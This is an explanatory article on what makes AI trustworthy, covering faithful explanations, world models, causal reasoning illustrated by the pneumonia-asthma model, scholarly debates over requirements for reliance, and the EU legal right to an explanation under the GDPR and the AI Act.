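# Explanation, World Models and Causal Reasoning as Requirements for Trustworthy AI

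## What reliance on an AI system asks of it

Trustworthy AI is artificial intelligence that people have good reason to rely on, and the term also names the research field devoted to studying what those reasons could be. Much of this research concerns three requirements: a system should give the real reasons for its outputs, keep an accurate model of the situation it works in, and predict the effects of an action, whether it takes the action itself or a person does so on its advice. Researchers disagree about how far current systems meet these requirements and whether a system must meet them before people can sensibly rely on it.

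Most of the argument is about deep learning systems, which are programs whose behaviour comes from a neural network with many layers, whereas older programs followed rules that people wrote. A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units, each of which combines numbers from the layer before it according to adjustable weights. Training sets these weights automatically, changing them in small steps until the network's outputs fit a body of data. There can be billions of weights, and an engineer cannot find out why the network produced a particular output by looking through them.

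A large language model is a deep learning system trained to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, to follow instructions. Reasoning models are language models trained to write intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Many language models now also work as agents, which pursue a goal over several steps by choosing and carrying out actions, such as running commands on a computer. An agent can act on a wrong prediction before anyone has checked it.

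### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behavior, and either can occur without the other. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the experimental literature, allows for reliance with little or no trust. For example, a clerk whose employer requires the use of a program has to rely on it whether or not they trust it.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) treats trustworthiness as a property of the system and defines it relative to a "contract", a stated thing that a person counts on the system to do, such as diagnosing correctly or treating two groups of applicants alike. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system if she believes it can keep the contract and accepts that she may be worse off if it fails. On this account,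 the question of whether a system is trustworthy makes sense only once someone has specified the contract.

Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring how much people trust the system, making the system worse, and measuring trust again. If trust does not change, something else was producing it, perhaps a well-designed interface.

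A patient may trust a doctor because the doctor's reasoning makes sense to her, or because the doctor has a long record of correct diagnoses. The paper calls the corresponding kinds of trust in AI "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". Intrinsic trust requires a true explanation, because the user must understand the process the model actually follows and find that it agrees with her own idea of sound reasoning on the task. Extrinsic trust requires a good test or a good record. A medical project from the 1990s shows why a good test may not be enough.

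### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, scoring 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted risk factors. (The score is the chance that a model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived; random guessing would score 0.5.) The project's researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

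The researchers were alarmed by the output of another program, which was less accurate but learned rules that a person could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. The researchers took the rule to the project's doctors. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), reports that the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, which was so effective that fewer of them died.

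The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team could have repaired it, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but the networks might have learned other such patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, the networks might have rated pregnancy as safe. The team used logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but a person could correct it by changing a single weight.

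Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to the data: 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. They fitted an interpretable model, one simple enough in form that a person can read how it reaches its outputs. It computes

risk score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where β₀ is a baseline, each xⱼ is a fact about the patient, each fⱼ is a curve that a doctor can look at, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of facts. The model scored 0.857, slightly above logistic regression at 0.843 and random forests, a less readable method, at 0.846. The asthma pattern turned up again. So did two patterns that the original project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk; the researchers suspected early or aggressive care there as well. An expert can delete such a term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the score.

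The asthma rule is not an error in the model. In the lecture slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know who will die under the care that patients now get. If a hospital used the same score to decide whom to admit, it would deny asthma patients the care that lowers their risk, and the score would no longer be accurate for them.

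The model's readability let people see the rule, but they had to explain it themselves. Caruana and colleagues state that their graphs accurately explain the model's predictions, but that the model is still based on correlation. The model also lacked information about whether each patient went to intensive care, which was not among the 46 facts recorded per patient.

### The same case in numbers

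The counts in this table are invented. Suppose a hospital has treated 10,000 pneumonia patients.

| Invented data | Intensive care | Ordinary care | All patients, as observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 45 of 900 died (5%) | 30 of 100 died (30%) | 75 of 1,000 died (7.5%) |
| Without asthma | 36 of 900 died (4%) | 972 of 8,100 died (12%) | 1,008 of 9,000 died (11.2%) |

In the last column, asthma looks protective, with a death rate of 7.5% against 11.2% for patients without it. A model trained on these records without data on care would predict a lower risk for asthma patients, and it would stay accurate as long as the hospital kept treating patients the same way. If the hospital instead gave everyone ordinary care, the death rate would be 30% with asthma and 12% without, so the model's ranking would be wrong. About 300 of the 1,000 asthma patients would die, instead of 75.

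That calculation assumes the 100 asthma patients who got ordinary care were otherwise like the 900 who did not. They probably would not be in a real hospital, because doctors send sicker patients to intensive care. Severity would then be a confounder, which is a common cause of two variables (here care and death) that makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. If the 100 were the milder cases, 30% is too low an estimate for the whole group.

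The change of policy is also a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it meets in use. Here, using the model causes the shift. Asthma patients with low scores would start to die and the model's accuracy would drop, which could alert the hospital to the problem. But *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a harmful model can stay accurate. In its hypothetical example, a clinic reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients predicted to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours, although fast-growing tumours respond better to it. The clinic now withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped, and they die sooner. The model then separates short survivors from long ones even better than before, so anyone checking only its accuracy would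 conclude that it was a success.

### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Judea Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them.

Association concerns which things occur together. For example, the records directly give the probability that a pneumonia patient with asthma will die, P(death | asthma) = 7.5%.

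Intervening on a variable means setting it to a value, which differs from observing that it has that value. Pearl writes the probability that a patient with asthma would die if the hospital gave her ordinary care as P(death | do(ordinary care), asthma), which is 30% under the assumption above. Records alone cannot supply that assumption, however many there are. Two hospitals could have the same table, one because intensive-care beds ran out at random and the other because its doctors kept only the mildest cases out of intensive care, yet the true death rate under the new policy would differ between them. The causal hierarchy theorem makes this limit exact. Once the causal assumptions are in place, the effect can be estimated from the records. If asthma is the only confounder, the death rate with ordinary care for everybody is the rate in each group weighted by the group's size, 0.30 × 0.1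 + 0.12 × 0.9 = 13.8%, compared with 12.2% among the patients who actually received ordinary care.

Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, would a patient with asthma who survived in intensive care have died under ordinary care? Even a perfect experiment can't settle this, because nobody can treat the same patient both ways. Suppose a trial confirms the rates of 30% and 5%, so that out of 100 asthma patients, 30 would die under ordinary care and 5 in intensive care. If those 5 are among the 30, then 25 of the 95 survivors in intensive care would have died under ordinary care. If they are 5 different people, 30 of the 95 would have. The trial is therefore consistent with any probability between 26% and 32% that this patient would have died.

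Medical users unknowingly treat associations as predictions of what would happen under an intervention. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, point out that a doctor who offers treatment to high-risk patients reads the score as the risk without treatment, although some of the patients whose data produced the score were treated. Models for "prediction under intervention" instead estimate the outcome under a specified treatment, using trial data or records adjusted for confounders. *From algorithms to action* (2024) argues that larger datasets and more flexible algorithms will not close the gap between accuracy and usefulness for decisions, because the gap is causal.

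### Faithful and plausible explanations

People found the asthma rule because the model was readable and so served as its own explanation. A neural network can't be read this way, so people often use a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output, or they ask a language model to explain itself. In both cases, the explanation is separate from the computation and may not match it.

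Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the output, and plausible if it convinces the person who reads it. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's real reasoning.

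An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words behind each of its answers, but instead highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because the highlights show whether the answer is correct, even though every one misrepresents what the model did. Human judges cannot certify faithfulness either, because people who understood the model would not need the explanation, and people who don't can only report how convincing it is.

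Researchers can only test faithfulness indirectly, for example by deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation simpler than the model can be faithful for every input, and they would rather ask how faithful it is and for which inputs. That seems the right question for a user too, though it is harder to answer than a yes-or-no question.

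### Two senses of "world model"

The second requirement, an accurate picture of the situation, is usually called a "world model", a term people use for two different things. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict.

In the weaker sense, a world model is a representation of the current state, the facts about a situation that determine what can happen next. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, and the model is the robot's position on a floor plan, represented in the activity of its network. Researchers look for a world model with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from the network's internal activity.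 The probe has to be simple because a complicated one might work out the fact by itself. Li and colleagues also require that an equally simple classifier fail when it gets only the raw input. Otherwise the fact could be read directly from the input, and the network did nothing to represent it. Nor do they infer a world model from accuracy, since a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and it would be odd to say that it had a model of the game.

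In the stronger sense, a world model predicts how the environment will change, including in response to actions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of work on robots and other systems that act, uses the term this way and warns that a realistic-looking forecast does not show that the model has captured what a robot's actions do. A system can have one kind of world model without the other. For example, a video generator may produce convincing futures while losing track of an object that has gone out of view. In the hospital, a system with the weaker kind would represent which patients are in intensive care, but it would need the stronger kind to predict what happens if they leave. This is the intervention question again, and it is the one that matters most for an agent.

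### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A theorem holds for every system that satisfies its assumptions, but it does not establish whether any real product satisfies them. In experiments on small networks, such as those trained on a board game, researchers can compare a network's internal activity with rules they know completely, and alter that activity to see whether the output changes accordingly. Networks many thousands of times larger may not work the same way. Tests of large language models measure the systems people use, and a tester can aim them at one contract, but as Jacovi, Miller and colleagues stress, a pass supports trust only if the test cases resemble the ones that will come up later. Studies of users can show whether explanations improve decisions, but not whether the explanations are faithful, as the punctuation example shows. Records of deployed systems cover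 real conditions and real harm, but nobody controls which cases occur, and a record of what happened after a hospital followed a model's advice does not show what would have happened if the hospital had ignored that advice.

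## The proposed requirements and the arguments over them

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) lists 16 capabilities that a general AI system should have before people trust it where mistakes have serious consequences. Doug Lenat led Cyc, a four-decade project to write common-sense knowledge by hand in formal logic, and the list partly describes what he had been trying to build. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of deep learning. Lenat and Marcus exempt calculators and calendar apps, which lack nearly all 16 capabilities, because people understand when and how far to trust them.

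Lenat and Marcus give a numbered list of capabilities but don't group them. The table groups them by whether they mainly concern explanation, knowledge of the world or reasoning, though a few, such as ethics and speed, fit only loosely.

| Group | Capability | What the system should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Explanation | Recount the reasoning behind any answer, with the source of each step |
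| | Pro and con arguments | Give the case for and against each answer when a question has no single right one |
| | Meta-knowledge | Assess what it knows, where that came from and how good it is at a task |
| | Explicit ethics | Follow principles that everyone it affects can inspect |
| Knowledge of the world | Broad and deep knowledge | Use common sense and models of everyday matters such as traffic, and look up the rest |
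| | Contexts | Tell where, when and for whom a statement holds |
| | Theory of mind | Keep a model of what the other person knows and wants, and of itself |
| | Language and embodiment | Converse, see or handle objects as far as the job requires |
| Reasoning | Deduction | Conclude that Andorra has borders, given that all countries do |
| | Induction | Expect most members of a new species to have eight legs after hearing of one that does |
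| | Analogy | Compare a thing with distant and seemingly unrelated things |
| | Abduction | Find the best explanation, e.g. that the chairs in a room are the ones that stood there last night |
| | Quantifiers | Tell "Every Swede has a king" (the same one) from "Every Swede has a mother" |
| | Modal statements | Follow what people hope, fear or believe, including beliefs about other people's beliefs |
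| | Defeasibility | Withdraw a conclusion when new information overturns it |
| | Speed | Answer fast enough for the task |

Under the explanation requirement, a user who keeps asking "why?" should get more and more basic knowledge until the answers reach first principles or accepted facts, and should be able to find out where each piece came from. Lenat and Marcus concede that people seldom ask this much of each other outside science and very important decisions. Even a faithful explanation can fall short of this requirement. In the readable pneumonia model, for example, a doctor can see that asthma lowers the score, but the model contains no explanation of why it does.

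Lenat and Marcus's requirement about contexts would have helped in the hospital. They want a system to reason about the conditions under which a statement holds and to work out what the user will do with its answer. For example, standing up to cheer is good advice at a football match but bad advice in a lecture, and the right answer to "Who is the king of Sweden?" depends on the year. A system that met the requirement would treat "asthma patients are at low risk" as true under current care, and would take into account that an admission decision changes that care.

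Almost everything people know is true only by default, so a system has to revise its conclusions as new information arrives. Lenat and Marcus note that even the rule that every person has an older biological mother must have exceptions, or there would already have been infinitely many people. In critical uses, the system may also have to tell people that an earlier answer was wrong. It should make its own limits clear by not presenting a wild guess as confidently as a well-supported answer, and it should be able to describe what would change its conclusion.

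Lenat and Marcus's list has no separate entry for predicting the effects of an action; they treat planning as a combination of the other capabilities. Marcus had earlier given causality a more central place, when Marcus and Davis (2019), in *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, called for systems that grasp time, space and causality from the moment they are built. Their example was a young child who sees a cheese grater for the first time and can work out what the sharp-edged holes are for. The omission from the later list matters because a system could trace every step of its reasoning to a source and still wrongly predict the effects of an intervention if the source reports only associations.

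### Failures from 2023 and later models

Lenat and Marcus support their list with mistakes by the chatbots of early 2023. When a physician asked ChatGPT for the source of an unexpected answer, it cited a nonexistent article, which it attributed to real authors and a real journal. Lawyers were sanctioned for citing six cases that ChatGPT had made up. Lenat and Marcus also cite a study by Chen and colleagues, which found that language models' answers on whether a number is prime could change from one month to the next.

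ChatGPT also made mistakes about everyday knowledge. It told Lenat and Marcus that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but when they asked whether he dies during the play, it answered that there was no way to know. It also gave wrong answers about whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe and whether skateboard wheels would work as well if they weren't round. Lenat and Marcus suggest that this happens because people rarely write down what everyone knows, so a system that learns from text may never come across it.

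These are single exchanges with chatbots more than three years old, with no count of how often they got such questions right. Current models draw subtler inferences from unstated knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they work out many implied meanings, for example that a colleague praised only for being on time may not be held in high regard. The computer scientist Ronald Brachman, also a critic, grants in an interview, Northeastern University's *Giving AI Some Common Sense*, that some very large neural networks already answer commonsense questions convincingly. The question about cats is therefore poor evidence against a 2026 model. The invented references are still relevant because they concern whether a system can detect gaps in its knowledge, and a model could answer every question about cats correctly and still invent a source.

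### Reasons that guide behaviour

In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021), Brachman and Hector Levesque define common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge from experience to achieve practical goals, and they do not think correct answers are enough. They compare a program that only draws conclusions on request to a calculator for facts, because the person pressing the button has chosen the question, has the goals, and decides what to do with the result. They apply this criticism to Cyc too, including a demonstration in which Lenat had it draw complex inferences about *Romeo and Juliet*. Cyc could meet much of Lenat's own list and still lack common sense as they define it.

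On their account, people do most things by routine and turn to common sense when something unusual interrupts. A driver stops at a red light without thinking about it. If the light is stuck, she has to realise that it is broken, remember what traffic lights are for, and find a safe way across. Penguin Random House's summary of their book, *Machines like Us*, gives two requirements for trusting an autonomous machine in such situations: it must have reasons for what it does and be able to accept advice. Levesque adds in a TechTarget interview, *The need for common sense in AI systems*, that a system must do more than recite the right principles when asked, and that the principles have to "actually guide the behavior".

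The two requirements belong together, because if a reason guides behaviour, correcting the reason changes the behaviour. This suggests testing a system by telling it that its reason is mistaken and seeing whether it acts differently. The logistic regression for pneumonia would pass a simple version of this test, since changing the weight on asthma changes the scores.

A language model can fail such a test even when it states the rule correctly. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe an experiment by Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completed a poem whose first line ended in "out" by ending the third line with "soft". When the researchers asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they do not.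 Queloz and Beckmann caution that such behaviour can't show whether the network lacked a means of applying the rule or had one that other mechanisms overrode. One poem by an older model also can't establish how often current models fail. But it does show that testing a system's explanations can't replace testing what it does.

Brachman and Levesque propose a research programme but have no working system to show that it would succeed. They acknowledge that decades of earlier work on common sense had not produced one either. In the Northeastern University interview, Brachman says that a purely neural system might eventually behave sensibly overall, but he suspects that current designs will need additions based on different technology.

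### Reckoning and judgment

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith asked for judgment, which goes deeper than usable knowledge. In the abstract of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, he describes "judgment" as deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and accountable to the situation, and distinguishes it from "reckoning", the calculation at which computers excel. He counts both the older logic-based AI and deep learning as reckoning.

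Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), a review of Smith's book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes an example about a USB stick. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the stick in slot A, but a trickster swaps the stick for another just before the computer does so. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick. Smith argues that it could not have done otherwise, because it cannot distinguish the stick the user meant from whatever is in the slot. Judgment, in his sense, requires a system to treat its representations as being about real things, to defer to the world when its representations don't match it, and to care about the difference.

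Part of this is an engineering problem. A program can catch the swap by checking the stick's serial number before copying. But someone would have had to think of that check in advance, and Smith could reply that a person who cares about the file will come up with checks that nobody has listed. It is much less clear what it would take for a machine to care. Lucy Keer, who wrote the Drossbucket review, could not always tell whether Smith was sketching a specific mechanism or a general vision.

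Melanie Mitchell's tribute, *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, argues that the distinction between reckoning and judgment still applies to language models. She credits AI reckoning with gold medals in mathematics competitions and the prediction of protein structures, but thinks that a chatbot has no self for which anything is at stake. Smith greatly feared that people would rely on reckoning in situations that require judgment. To act on that warning, a hospital would need to know which of its decisions require judgment, and Smith provides no test for this. He also presents judgment as a standard people should aspire to. People often fall short of it, so a machine that lacks it will not necessarily make worse decisions than the person it replaces.

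*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides a similar contrast into seven differences between people and language models: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition and value. This is easier to work with because researchers can test how well a model predicts the effects of interventions, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy, without first settling whether it cares about anything.

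### The doctor and the unusual case

Queloz and Beckmann argue that people who use AI cannot avoid asking what it understands, even if they have no interest in philosophy. They imagine a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case, gets an intriguing diagnosis, and has to decide how far to trust it.

She might look up its score on a standard test and find that it is 95%. Suppose the test has 1,000 cases, 40 of them unusual. One model could get 950 of the 960 ordinary cases right and none of the unusual ones. Another could get 912 ordinary cases and 38 unusual ones right. Both would score 95%, but only the second would be useful to her.

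High scores can come from shortcuts. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment in which Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It did so reliably, but by using the names of actors who happened to appear mostly in positive or mostly in negative reviews. When the researchers swapped in a name with the opposite association, the classification often flipped.

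The doctor could instead look at how the model has done on cases like her patient's. Queloz and Beckmann reply that she doesn't know which cases those are. Patients with the same symptoms may have different diseases, and one disease may cause different symptoms in different patients. To pick out the relevantly similar cases, she would need to know what is causing her patient's illness, which is what she wanted the model to tell her.

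They conclude that she needs evidence about the process inside the model. She might ask whether its diagnosis depends on the factors that actually make a difference to the disease, or whether it fits with the model's answers about treatment and complications. They think she is then asking about understanding, whether or not she uses the word, because philosophers have proposed each of these as a mark of it.

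Lindsey and colleagues (2025) have produced evidence of this sort, which Queloz and Beckmann use as a case study. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and had it name one more symptom to ask about. Its leading answer was visual disturbances. Inside the network, they found activity representing preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that the description had not named. When they suppressed this activity, the leading answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. The model had apparently inferred a disease from the symptoms and then another symptom from the disease, much as a doctor would.

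Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that this supports trust only for that type of diagnosis in that type of case, and the largest models are too complex for anyone to reverse-engineer in full. For now, the two suggest also testing behaviour in more demanding ways, for example by making an irrelevant change to the wording of a case and then changing a detail that should affect the diagnosis.

Their argument against track records also proves somewhat less than it seems to. The doctor knows at least that her case puzzled her. A hospital could record every case that puzzled its doctors, along with the model's diagnosis and the one doctors eventually confirmed. If the model had been right in 70% of them, that figure would be useful, and the hospital could compile it without a theory of her patient's disease. The figure is an average, and her patient may not be typical, but she relies on the same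 kind of average when she consults a specialist with a good reputation. The argument is stronger where nobody has such a record or could ever collect one.

### The case for relying on results

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine rightly puts results before explanations. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, set out his argument before disputing it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Withholding these drugs until someone could explain them would have harmed patients needlessly.

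A convincing but wrong explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. When causes are this poorly understood, London considers careful testing better evidence than a plausible account of why something should work. If an opaque model detects more disease than a readable one, a hospital that chooses the readable one leaves some patients undiagnosed. He calls a general preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" when no other benefits make up for the missed diagnoses.

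London also draws a different lesson from the pneumonia project, which is that the error would have been to use an actuarially correct model for another decision. A readable model might even encourage that error, since people easily mistake a plausible association for a cause. He proposes limiting each model to uses for which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as doctors prescribe a drug for particular conditions.

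Others add that human decisions are opaque too. Hatherley and colleagues quote Zerilli and colleagues (2019), who observe that people are often mistaken about their real motives and make up reasons afterwards. If hospitals accept this in doctors, a stricter standard for software needs a justification. Queloz and Beckmann offer a partial justification. They agree that people overestimate their own understanding, but in people the ability to explain a task and the ability to do it usually go together. A doctor's good explanation is therefore some evidence of competence, even if it misdescribes how she reached her decision. GPT-4o's failed rhyme suggests that this inference is less reliable with a language model.

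The comparison with aspirin is also imperfect. A randomised trial of aspirin measures the effect of taking it, even if nobody knows the mechanism, whereas a model's accuracy on past records measures only an association. An equivalent trial of the model would have randomly chosen hospitals use it and compare their death rates with those of the other hospitals. Unlike aspirin, the models that Chen and colleagues tested also changed from month to month.

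Hatherley and colleagues object that greater accuracy may not help patients. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results, especially when they find the algorithm opaque. Some pathologists in a study by Cai and colleagues (2019) wanted software only to point out suspicious areas, and didn't need it to be very accurate. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore. Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who denies that readable models have to be less accurate. The objection that doctors may ignore a model is a good one against judging it by accuracy alone, but not against judging it by results, because a trial that measured patients' health would pick up the effect of ignored advice.

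### Common cases and rare ones

A track record can establish more about a system when the task comes up often and the outcomes are known. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n reaches about 3/p. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a tester needs about 3,000 cases in a row without a failure. For a rate of one in a million, the tester needs about three million.

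London's argument fits a program that screens eye scans for damage from diabetes. The program handles thousands of similar cases, specialists can check the results, and the hospital doesn't need an explanation of how the network works. The argument fits much less well when the operators of a power station want advice about an unprecedented kind of accident. Such situations are closer to the critics' concerns, which are serious errors for Lenat and Marcus and unanticipated events for Brachman and Levesque. Reasons that an operator can inspect and correct are valuable here because they are available before anything goes wrong. But evidence of understanding also gets weaker in unfamiliar conditions. A network that reasons soundly about preeclampsia may not do so about a newly discovered disease.

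Hospitals could run a trial of a model for pneumonia admissions, because the disease is common and deaths are easy to count. But the model could save lives on average while harming a group too small to show up in the results. If 5 patients in 10,000 had a condition that the model wrongly treated as protective, the overall death rate would barely change. A doctor reading the model could notice the mistake before any patient died because of it.

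The need for an explanation also depends on whether someone can check an answer before acting on it. A review of the arguments about medical AI, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against every medical system that lacks explanations. The doctor with the perplexing patient may be able to order a blood test that confirms or rules out the model's suggestion. If so, she hardly needs to know how the model arrived at it. An autonomous system might start the treatment without ordering the test.

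## The legal right to an explanation

When an AI system turns someone down for a loan, that person cannot choose how far to rely on it, as a doctor can, but in some cases has a legal right to an explanation. In the European Union, this right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks. The United States has an older, narrower rule about credit.

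### Automated decisions under the GDPR

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a Court of Justice of the European Union judgment about a refused phone contract, sets out the relevant articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

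Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask the "controller", the organisation responsible for processing her data, whether it makes such decisions about her. If it does, it must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences.

Neither article contains the word "explanation". The word appears in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's preamble and is not binding by itself. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), scholars have therefore disagreed about whether the GDPR creates a full right to an explanation or only a very limited right to be informed. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many automated decisions fall outside these rules altogether.

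The word "solely" excludes many decisions that rely partly on automation. If a loan officer genuinely weighs a score along with other evidence, the decision is not solely automated. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The scoring company can then owe the customer an explanation even though another company refused the contract.

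### The ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice's judgment concerns CK, an Austrian woman. A mobile operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her anything more, and lost in 2019.

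Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it calculated her score by giving certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, which made no sense if she had been refused a €10 contract because of the same assessment. After losing the case, the company sent her nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

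CK took the city to a Vienna court, which asked an expert what the company should have disclosed. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to provide a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

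On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result in their case. Dun & Bradstreet must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data in a way that lets her understand which of those data it used. It can't use the complexity of the calculation as a reason to refuse. Nor can it just send her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. If the actual assessment differed from the one the company had described to CK, the company must also explain the difference.

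A company that thinks the information contains trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

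The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify that the decision was really based on what the company told her. The Court's answer does not include such a right. She is entitled to a true explanation and to check her personal data for errors, but checking the explanation itself may fall to an authority or a judge.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act's right to an explanation can apply even when a person makes the final choice, so it covers some decisions that the GDPR misses. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring, education, law enforcement and credit scoring. Listed systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects,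 and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the "deployer", the organisation using the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

A diagnostic program that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device falls under Annex I, so Article 86 gives patients no right to an explanation of its output. The article also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, suggests that this condition may limit the article's practical effect.

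It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), gave Article 86's starting date as 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council's Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable. The dates below come from the regulation, except August 2025, which comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

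| Starting date | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI; a duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI, which the Omnibus has since weakened |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models; penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | General starting date, including most duties to inform people about AI systems and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
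| 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | Classification of, and requirements for, high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | The same for high-risk systems under Annex I |

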